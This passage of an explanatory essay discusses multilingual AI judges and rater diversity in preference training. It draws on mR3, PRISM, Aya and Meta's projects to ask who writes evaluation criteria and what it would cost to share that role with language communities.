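Multilingual judges seem to help users of the finished models. The mR3 team used its judge to train a Qwen model, and the model's win rate against GPT-4.1-mini across 23 languages, as scored by another AI judge, rose from 39.1 to 45.2 percent. In English alone it rose from 49.1 to 57.3 percent, so English speakers may have gained most, though the English figures have a margin of error of about four points either way. Aya's volunteers supplied some of the training questions, but mR3's judgments determined which answers counted as good.

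### More raters, or different authors?

González Barman and colleagues argue that more diverse raters would correct much of the bias. They say no single rater has to be balanced, because people with different backgrounds expose one another's blind spots. PRISM supports this argument, since panels drawn from one group served other groups less well. So does the earlier two-group example, where changing the mix of raters was enough to reverse the model's usual answer.

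However, one of their own examples suggests the opposite. Primatologists used to explain social hierarchies mainly by what males did, until more women entered the field and noticed the active role of females. As researchers, these women could ask new questions and publish new explanations. If they had been hired to fill in a form about male dominance, they would have had much less chance to correct the theory.

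A follower of Bourdieu would therefore expect little to change while the same people write the criteria. The absence of Wolof, Meta's English-only instructions and the English rubrics inside M-Prometheus all fit that expectation. PRISM fits it less well, because nobody gave its raters any criteria. Anthropic's experiment also fits less well, because the model trained on the public's principles scored much like the one trained on the company's principles on most tests. Perhaps it matters less who writes the criteria than Bourdieu's account implies, or perhaps the two sets of principles were similar because Anthropic's staff edited both and the voting rule removed anything divisive.

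Extra raters can have little effect if they supply few of the comparisons. If group B in the two-group example supplied 5 percent of the comparisons instead of none, the rate at which the model with the weak penalty writes group A's favorite would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. New raters correct a bias only if there are enough of them or if the developer keeps their preferences separate, and the developer decides both. On present evidence, wider recruitment can change a model's behavior, but the same people still decide by how much.

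### What sharing the criteria would cost

Asking people for their opinions is fairly cheap. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, so paying 1,500 participants cost about £16,000 before fees and staff time.

Keeping people involved for longer is harder. Aya took a year. Its organizers added Google login after finding that the chat service Discord was inaccessible or little used in some countries. Power cuts ended some volunteers' meetings early, and a group of 35 Burmese speakers withdrew when civil war spread. In Meta's project, many raters over 55 needed help by video call.

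If each language community wrote its own rubric, developers would also lose a common scale, and a score of 80 in Hindi would no longer mean the same as 80 in French. Somebody would have to speak for each community, even though people within one country disagree a great deal. A panel of Hindi speakers in Delhi could become the kind of delegates Bourdieu described, with power over millions who never chose them.

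Meta could have made a smaller change. It had already paid professionals to translate more than a thousand prompts, so translating a page or two of instructions would have added little to the cost. Accepting explanations in Hindi would have cost more because the project would have needed auditors who read Hindi, and they would have decided which of those explanations were good enough.
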